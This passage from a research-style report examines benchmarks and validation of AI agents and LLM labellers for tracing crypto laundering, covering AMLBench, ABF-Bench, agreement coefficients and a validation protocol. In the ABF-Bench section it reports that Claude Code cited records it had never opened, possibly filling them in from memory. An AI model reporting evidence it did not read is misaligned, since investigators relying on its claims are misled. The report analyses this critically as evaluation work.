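| Upbit | 431,719 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Average of all 24 cases | – | 84.7% | 59.7% | 80.8% |

These are macro averages, so every case counts equally, whether it has 20 annotated transfers or 431,719. If we pool the transfers instead, coverage is about 3 percent and recall is 1.7 percent, because the agent saw very little of the three largest cases.

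### Where the annotations came from

The annotations for the Bybit case rely on security companies' tags. The other 23 incidents all appear in a dataset labelled by an algorithm that *Towards Understanding Crypto Money Laundering in Web3* describes. The algorithm starts from the thief's tagged addresses and follows the money until it reaches a service such as an exchange, on the assumption that accounts along the way are usually laundering too. It treats an unknown account with very many transactions as a service, on the theory that launderers keep a low profile.

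The researchers could check the algorithm only on the theft from the exchange Upbit, because Etherscan had tagged the laundering accounts in that case. More than 90 percent of the addresses the algorithm found in the first eight layers were right.

An agent can therefore lose points for disagreeing with the algorithm where the algorithm is wrong. Fu and colleagues avoided an obvious form of this problem in *FLOWSHIELD*, their earlier study of laundering detection, by leaving one tracing algorithm out of the comparison on two datasets whose labels it had produced. An AI agent that merely follows similar rules is harder to exclude, since nobody can easily tell how much of its score comes from the similarity.

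### How labelling conventions enter the score

In the Lendf.Me case, 192 of the 193 annotated transfers that the agent left out had a value of zero. Removing those 192 from the annotations raises recall from 63.5 to 99.7 percent without any change in the agent's tracing. RiskTagger's results similarly differed from its experts' judgments on tiny transfers.

Conventions can also create differences between models. Fu and colleagues ran four OpenAI models three times each on the theft from Cashio. GPT-6 Astra's average recall was 80 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra's was 50 percent, although every run found all 14 annotated transfers that moved money from the first clue onwards. The models differed mainly in whether they included zero-value transfers and earlier activity.

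In the Vulcan Forged case, all 712 transfers that the agent submitted matched the annotations, but it left out some payments because stolen money had mixed with other money and it couldn't confirm the connection. These omissions lowered its recall, though many investigators would probably prefer its caution.

Some low scores do reflect bad tracing. In the ATO case, the agent submitted 333 of the 334 transfers in the records, which explains both its perfect recall and its 15 percent precision. Someone has to read the disputed transfers to tell this kind of failure from a difference in conventions.

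### How ABF-Bench checks a claim

Yu and colleagues built ABF-Bench from the Bybit theft, following the money for 90 days across Ethereum and Bitcoin. An agent receives a limited number of queries and some starting points taken from the FBI's notice and Bybit's list of addresses. It must cite the ledger records that support each movement of money it reports. A program applies fixed rules to those records and returns one of three verdicts. The examples here are invented.

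| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The cited records establish the movement | The agent reports a transfer of 100 ether, and the record shows 100 ether |
| Invalid | The records contradict the claim, or the claim misdescribes the operation | The agent reports 100 ether, but the record shows 80 |
| Indeterminate | The records neither establish the claim nor contradict it | The agent reports that money crossed a bridge, but cites only the deposit and not the payout |

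The third verdict is necessary because a missing record doesn't prove that nothing happened. For example, a bridge may have made a payout that the agent failed to find.

The checking program doesn't use an answer key. A separate grader compares the valid movements with a hidden reference graph of the movements the agent should have found. ABF-Bench thus checks whether a movement happened separately from whether it belongs in the answer, while AMLBench combines the two questions. If an agent reports a real movement that isn't in the graph, ABF-Bench still treats it as valid, although it adds nothing to recall and lowers precision. AMLBench would count the same report as an error.

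### Deciding where the trail ends

Recall still depends on the reference graph, so someone has to decide where the graph stops. Yu and colleagues chose conservative rules that end tracing at services that hold customers' money, at mixers, at bridges the benchmark doesn't support, and wherever stolen money mixes with other money.

The last of these is called the purity rule. On Ethereum, an account's holding enters the traced region when stolen money arrives while it is empty, and leaves when money from elsewhere arrives. Suppose an empty account receives 10 stolen ether and sends 4 onwards. That payment is in the graph, but if 5 ether then arrives from an unrelated source, any later payments are outside it. Under the "poison" convention, which treats any mixture as fully tainted, they would all be inside. The purity rule avoids arguments about mixed money, but it leaves out laundering that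 an investigator would want to follow.

People reviewed the resulting graph and its evidence, and revised the starting points, boundaries and rules before the software rebuilt it. A filter then removed tasks that depended on an unsettled interpretation and required the checking program to accept evidence for every remaining movement. Of the 58 tasks, 33 passed. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but they cover only the parts of the theft where the answer is fairly clear. Someone labelling the whole case would also have to label the less clear parts.

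The graph still depends on one kind of judgement. In the scored tasks, 113 of the 2,044 movements end at a custodial service (one that holds customers' money) that the task doesn't name, so the agent must recognise it from its behaviour. Yu and colleagues sensibly kept such an endpoint only if someone could infer from the records what it was, but an inference about who runs an address is weaker evidence than a record of a transfer.

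### What the agents scored

The comparison used 31 of the 33 tasks. It left out one that had repeated technical failures and another whose graph became too large for the published query limit after a correction.

| System | Recall | Reported operations judged valid | Query budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABF agent harness, with GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 98% | 47% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 98% | 33% |
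| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.10 | 95% | 16% |
| Breadth-first tracing | 0.88 | 98% | 92% |

Yu and colleagues designed the first system, which keeps a running list of findings and open leads. Codex and Claude Code are general-purpose agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Breadth-first tracing, which uses no language model, examines every account one step from the start, then every account two steps away, and so on. It ranked first mainly because it kept searching, while the agents stopped with more than half of their queries unused. All three agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra, so agents with newer models may do better.

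Breadth-first tracing was bad at recognising unnamed custodial services. When it had examined such a service's outgoing transfers and could still continue, it never stopped, whereas the ABF harness stopped 89 percent of the time. It reported 367 valid movements beyond these services. Those movements happened, but a "valid" verdict isn't enough to label them as laundering, because a custodial service pools its customers' money and the movements may have had nothing to do with the thieves.

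Claude Code scored 0.10 because of a stricter rule about evidence, under which a movement counts towards recall only if the agent itself retrieved every record it cited. In 29 of its 31 runs, Claude Code cited records it hadn't opened, most of which it had seen only as entries in a list. The records did support most of its claims. If the grader had counted the unopened records, Claude Code's recall would have been 0.54, ahead of Codex.

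The 0.54 measures how much of the trail Claude Code described correctly, and the 0.10 measures how much it described from evidence it had read. The task instructions stated the rule, which suits forensic work because an investigator shouldn't cite an unread document. But the choice of rule changes the agents' ranking, even though a program checks every claim.

The rule also partly protects against an agent that remembers the case. Claude Code often recognised the Bybit theft, and Yu and colleagues suggest that it may have filled in the contents of unread records from its training. Comparing a claim with the ledger doesn't show whether the agent traced the money or remembered where it went. Even an agent that reads the records might choose which ones to open from memory. All the tasks come from this one famous theft, so the scores may not predict performance on a new one.

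### Which parts of a label a program can verify

A label such as "this account is laundering money from the theft" combines several claims, but the ledger is enough to verify only some of them.

| Claim | Can a program verify it? |
|---|---|
| This address sent 100 ether to that one | Yes |
| This transaction swapped one token for another | Yes, once people have defined a swap |
| Money left one blockchain and arrived on another | Often, if both ledgers contain matching evidence |
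| Money entered a known mixer | Yes |
| This withdrawal from the mixer belongs to the thief | Usually not |
| This payment from a mixed account contains stolen money | Only after people have chosen a convention |
| This person controls the address | Not from the ledger alone |
| The owner meant to hide the money's origin | No |
| The account deserves a High grade | Only if people define High in terms of checkable facts |

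Claims from the first row can easily fill a benchmark. *CryptoFlowBench* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents 39,184 tasks from 22 incidents, and 98.4 percent of them only require the agent to check whether a particular transfer exists. The other 636 require it to decide whether to follow a transfer, inspect it further, stop there or ignore it. The answer key for these 636 relies partly on incident reports that language-model agents collected and summarised, so it could still contain a language model's mistakes.

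The evidence for links across bridges varies in strength. *Bridging the Opacity* (2026) confirms a link between two blockchains only if evidence on both, such as a message identifier, points to a single candidate. *LOCARD* (Yu and Knottenbelt, 2026) narrows down the candidates by looking for transfers with suitable times and amounts. This is a good way to find leads, but it provides weaker support for a label because unrelated transfers can have similar times and amounts.

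Mixers are designed to remove this kind of evidence. With Tornado Cash, a user deposits a fixed amount of ether into a shared pool and later withdraws it to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that doesn't reveal which deposit was theirs. *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (Xing, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found such deposits in 18 of 20 thefts. About 95 percent of the 4,253 deposits were for exactly 100 ether, so the amounts do little to show which withdrawal matches which deposit.

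Xing and colleagues looked for indirect clues, such as a withdrawing address that had dealt with the thief's accounts before. They found possible matches in seven thefts, but public reports were specific enough to check the matches in only two. The reports supported 222 of 442 withdrawals in the KuCoin case and 47 of 82 in the Liquid case. Because the reports are incomplete, the researchers rightly don't count the other withdrawals as errors, though those withdrawals can't be counted as correct either.

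Mixed funds are a different problem because even complete records don't determine how much of each later payment counts as tainted. People have to choose the poison, haircut or purity rule, which a program can then apply perfectly.

An exchange's identity records may establish who owns an account, but not what the owner knew. A trader who unknowingly bought stolen ether and a launderer who was paid to move it could have identical transaction histories.

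RiskTagger's prompt doesn't define its four grades, and neither AMLBench nor ABF-Bench tests them. A team could write a definition that a program can apply. For example, High might mean that an account received at least 100 ether of traced money within five transfers of the theft, under the haircut convention, and isn't on a list of known exchanges. Two people using this definition and the same list would get the same grade, and experts would no longer have to check each account's arithmetic. They would still have to justify those limits and judge whether an account that meets them belongs to a launderer.

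## How much agreement is enough, and for which use?

When no program can check a label, evaluators have to decide how closely a labeller must match the experts. They use fixed cut-offs, comparisons with how well experts agree with each other, formal tests of whether a model can replace an annotator, and thresholds based on the consequences of errors. A labeller that agrees with the experts on 84 percent of labels passes some of these standards and fails others.

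### Fixed cut-offs

The statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the most popular scale for kappa in 1977. It calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, is stricter and advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80.

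RiskTagger gets a different verdict depending on which coefficient someone calculates from the published table of grades.

| Coefficient | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.77 | Substantial |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.83 | Almost perfect |
| Alpha, ignoring the order of the grades | 0.77 | Tentative conclusions only |
| Alpha, with squared distances between grades | 0.89 | Reliable |
| Alpha, ignoring the order and leaving out the 50 controls | 0.65 | Too low |

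The first four rows use the same labels, and the last row only drops the controls. Anyone who chooses the coefficient after seeing the results can therefore determine the verdict.

A model's agreement with people can also be rated substantial when it is clearly lower than people's agreement with each other. In *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. Its kappa with one of two human reviewers was 0.69, which they describe as substantial. But the model disagreed with the two reviewers on 10.5 and 13 percent of the grading decisions, while the reviewers disagreed with each other on 5.5 percent.

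### What AI evaluators accept in practice

RiskTagger's 84.1 percent agreement and kappa of 0.77 are ordinary by the standards of current practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models to grade medical AI. Median agreement with experts was 83 percent in the 13 studies it compared on that measure, with a range of 66 to 96 percent. The median kappa across ten studies was 0.78.

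The review also gives good reason not to treat the median as a pass mark. One grader, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts but only 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. A validation set of ordinary cases would have missed this weakness. A laundering labeller could have the same problem if it labels familiar patterns correctly but misses a changed detail that alters their meaning.

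Another grader's answers matched at least one expert 83 percent of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51 percent. Matching any one of several experts is much easier than matching the majority, so an agreement figure means little unless the study explains how it combined the experts' labels.

### Matching the agreement between experts

A more sensible standard is how often people doing the same task agree with each other. If two experts agree on 85 percent of accounts, requiring a model to agree with them on 95 percent is unreasonable.

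Several studies report both figures. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used models to judge formulas that other models had proposed. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label where conversations between two AI agents went wrong. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbots' replies to users who challenged them. The table also includes the Brazilian exams.

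| What the model labelled | Kappa between humans | Kappa between model and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answers | 0.82 | 0.69 and 0.64 |
| Scientific validity of formulas | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Structure of formulas (weighted kappa) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Agents' conversations (four labels) | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.73 |
| Replies to challenges | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The two columns aren't always comparable. For the formulas and the agents' conversations, the left-hand column gives the experts' agreement with each other, while the right-hand column gives the model's agreement with the experts' majority label. This gives the model an advantage, because a majority vote removes many individual slips, and an expert would usually match it more often than they match a colleague. Huang and colleagues also compared their graders with each of the five experts separately, which is better evidence, and got kappas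 from 0.66 to 0.88, still within the range for pairs of experts.

In the last row, the model agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did. The model may have applied the written categories more consistently than people do, and it may also have read them the same way as the first expert, since both worked from the same codebook. The kappas alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

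A model and an expert can have about the same kappa as two experts, even if the experts disagree mostly about hard cases and the model gets clear cases wrong. One label in the study by Alnasser and colleagues was whether a chatbot kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. The kappa was 0.52 between the model and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts, but the model matched the experts on only 44.9 percent of the replies where they agreed with each other.

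A model can also reach parity easily when the experts are unreliable. If two experts graded accounts at random, a model that graded at random would agree with them as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement among the digital forensics examiners studied by Sunde and Dror barely exceeded 0.5 on a similar scale, so a model could match it and still be of little use as an answer key. High agreement between experts isn't enough either if they all worked from the same security firm's report.

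Nobody can apply the parity standard to RiskTagger, because Lin and colleagues don't report how often their two experts agreed.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with people into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three human annotators and typically 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

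1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator matches more of the remaining annotators' labels. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model.
4. Subtract an allowance, called ε, from the annotator's share, and test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the result.
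5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the fact that a model's labels are much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. At 0.2, the test is surprisingly lenient. Suppose three experts and a model label 100 accounts:

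- On 69 accounts, everyone agrees.
- On 16, the three experts agree and the model disagrees with all of them.
- On 15, one expert is the odd one out (five accounts for each expert), and the model sides with the other two.

The model disagrees with the majority on 16 of the 100 accounts, while each expert disagrees with the majority on only five, so the model makes about three times as many errors as any expert. It still passes the test with an ε of 0.2, but fails with 0.15 or 0.1.

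The allowance therefore decides the result, and for laundering it adjusts the test in the wrong direction. It grows with the cost of hiring annotators but doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong label does. Expert time is expensive in this field partly because mistakes matter, which is a reason to be stricter with the model. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the model to beat more than half of the annotators when the stakes are high, but that wouldn't help here because the model in the example beats all three.

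They also warn that a researcher could get a model through the test by comparing it with weak annotators. They ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed, and to use an ε below 0.1 if agreement was low.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version of the test that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It replaces one of three human labels on each item with the model's and measures whether the three labels still agree about as well as before. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. The invented model fails badly. Pairs of experts disagree on 10 percent of accounts, and replacing one expert with the model raises that to about 17 percent.

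Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. One set of images had known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test's results. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. When people hardly agree, even a model that answers at random can pass. The researchers therefore recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, which is still far too low for an answer key.

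RiskTagger can't take either test, because both need three human labels per account and it had two experts. But it is possible to work out roughly what it would need. In a panel of two experts and the model, two of the three pairs include the model. If h is the experts' alpha with each other and m is the model's alpha with each expert, the model passes the newer test, before allowing for sampling error, when approximately:

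(h + 2m) / 3 > h − 0.1 × (1 − h)

With m at 0.77, RiskTagger passes the test only if h is below about 0.80. For this mix of grades, the experts would have to agree with each other on less than about 86 percent of accounts.

### Accounts with more than one defensible grade

These standards usually assume that each account has one right grade. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) studies items for which a careful person could defend several ratings. If each rater has to choose one, people and models may choose differently even when they would accept the same answers. For example, suppose an expert and a model both find None and Low defensible for some accounts. If the expert always chooses Low to be safe and the model always chooses None, their labels will differ on every such account even though they judge the accounts the same way.

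Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for every rating they consider reasonable, rather than making them pick one. In tests on 11 rating tasks, graders chosen by their agreement with single forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than graders chosen using the fuller ratings.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) shows that a model's apparent errors can increase with human disagreement. Five people rated each of thousands of conversational replies, and their agreement was low, with an average kappa of 0.33. A yes-or-no grader matched the most common human rating 93 percent of the time when all five people agreed, but 75.5 percent when only two had chosen it.

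In the Bybit test, the five accounts with tiny or zero-value transfers are the most obvious cases for accepting two grades. Accepting both None and Low for them would raise RiskTagger's agreement from 84.1 to 88.5 percent. But because the prompt doesn't define the grades, someone could also argue for accepting every one-step difference, which would raise agreement to 99 percent. The experts therefore have to record which grades they would accept before anyone sees the model's answers, so that accepting a second grade doesn't become a way to excuse errors.

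### A threshold based on costs

The other standards measure how much a model resembles people. A threshold based on costs depends on what happens when the model is wrong. If someone acts on a flag, the action is worthwhile when the chance that the flag is right exceeds:

cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

Suppose a bank considers wrongly freezing an innocent customer's account nine times as bad as failing to freeze a launderer's. It should freeze a flagged account only if the flag has at least a 90 percent chance of being right. If the bank only reviews the account, a false flag wastes an analyst's time. If each review costs $50 and each launderer caught saves $5,000, reviews pay for themselves as long as at least one flag in 100 is right.

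The harm each kind of error does can also decide which of two labellers with the same agreement is better. RiskTagger missed seven of the 17 High accounts and wrongly graded one other account High. The imaginary labeller with the same 84.1 percent agreement, whose errors went in both directions, missed four and wrongly graded four High. RiskTagger is the better choice for finding High accounts if a false accusation is worse than a miss, and the imaginary labeller is better if the reverse is true.

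People disagree about the costs, and innocent customers bear some of them. Still, an explicit estimate of those costs is easier to criticise than a choice between 0.77 and 0.80.

### Which uses RiskTagger's evidence supports

| Use | What someone has to show | Does RiskTagger's test show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting accounts for human review | Serious cases rarely end up near the bottom of the list | Yes, for accounts its search reached in the Bybit case |
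| Training data | A detector trained on the labels does well against separate expert labels | No |
| Ranking systems that are far apart | The gap is too large for label errors to reverse | Yes, if the gap is very large |
| Ranking systems that are close | How often the answer key wrongly credits or penalises each system | No |
| Absolute scores | Error rates for each class of account, with narrow intervals | No |
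| Accusing or blocking a named account | Very few false flags, and evidence about that account | No |

The evidence best supports using the labels to decide which accounts to review first. The 25 accounts that RiskTagger graded High or Medium included all 17 that the experts graded High, so a reviewer who began with those 25 would have seen every serious case. With such a small sample, finding all 17 is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 82 percent. Reviewers would also need another way to find accounts that the search never reached.

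Agreement is only indirect evidence that labels are good enough for training. A detector can average out random errors if it has enough examples, but it will learn consistent ones. RiskTagger's errors were very consistent, so a detector trained on its labels would probably learn to grade accounts too low.

Dorner and colleagues' result implies that an answer key with 84 percent agreement is sure to rank two systems correctly only if they are more than 32 points apart. If RiskTagger's true agreement is at the bottom of its 95 percent interval, 76 percent, the gap has to exceed 48 points. Either level of agreement is enough to distinguish a working tracer from a broken one, but to compare two good tracers, the team needs expert labels on a shared sample of accounts.

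Absolute scores are unreliable too. Label errors can shift them by up to 16 points, so a system that scores 80 could be right on anywhere from 64 to 96 percent of accounts. Readers can use the published table of grades to roughly correct the number of High accounts in the Bybit dataset, but not the score of a system that Lin and colleagues never tested.

Blocking accounts requires the most evidence, and RiskTagger provides the least for that use. The experts agreed with 10 of its 11 High grades, which is compatible with a true rate from 62 to 98 percent. If only 1 percent of accounts deserved a High grade, about 36 percent of its High grades would be correct at the same error rates. Automatically blocking every High account would also have blocked Bybit, the victim. Even a much lower error rate would describe only accounts in general, so accusing a particular owner requires evidence about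 that owner, which a person should check first.

### A validation protocol

A team that wants to use a labeller for more than sorting could proceed as follows.

1. Write down what each grade means, with rules for tiny transfers, mixed funds and exchange addresses. Have a few people try the definitions on practice accounts and fix whatever confuses them.

2. Choose the use, the kinds of accounts and the pass criterion before anyone labels the test accounts. For sorting, the criterion might be that at least 90 percent of the experts' High accounts land in High or Medium, with the lower end of the interval above 80 percent. RiskTagger would pass, but that proves little, because this criterion was written after its results were known.

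3. Reserve whole thefts for the test, and don't use them to write the prompt or choose its examples. Santos and colleagues improved their grader's prompt by studying its disagreements with human annotators. That is a good way to develop a prompt, but the annotations used for it can no longer provide an independent test. At least one theft should be more recent than the model's training data, so that the model can't rely on news coverage.

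4. Draw a random sample of known size from each group of accounts, including those the labeller left ungraded or never reached.

5. Recruit at least three experts who did not help to build the labeller. Each should work alone, without seeing the model's grades or the other experts', and record every grade they would accept as well as their first choice. Keep these original labels when the experts later settle their disagreements.

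6. Publish the full table of grades, with error rates and intervals for each grade. Report how often each expert agrees with each other expert and with the model on the same accounts, and how often the model is wrong where all the experts agree.

7. Alter some of the accounts and see whether the grades change as they should. For example, replace a mixer with an ordinary exchange, or reverse the direction of a payment. Then change something irrelevant, such as the order of the transactions, and check that the grade stays the same.

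8. If the labels will form an answer key, use the expert-labelled accounts to test several systems, including one built on the same model as the labeller and one built on a model from another company. Count how often the key gives each system credit for a wrong answer. If the related system gains noticeably more, correct each system's score separately or don't use the key to compare them.

9. Run the labeller several times on the same accounts to see how much its grades vary. Repeat the validation after any change to the model, the prompt or the software that selects transactions for it. The team can reuse the expert labels for this as long as nobody has tuned the labeller on them, but it should add accounts from new thefts as launderers change their methods.
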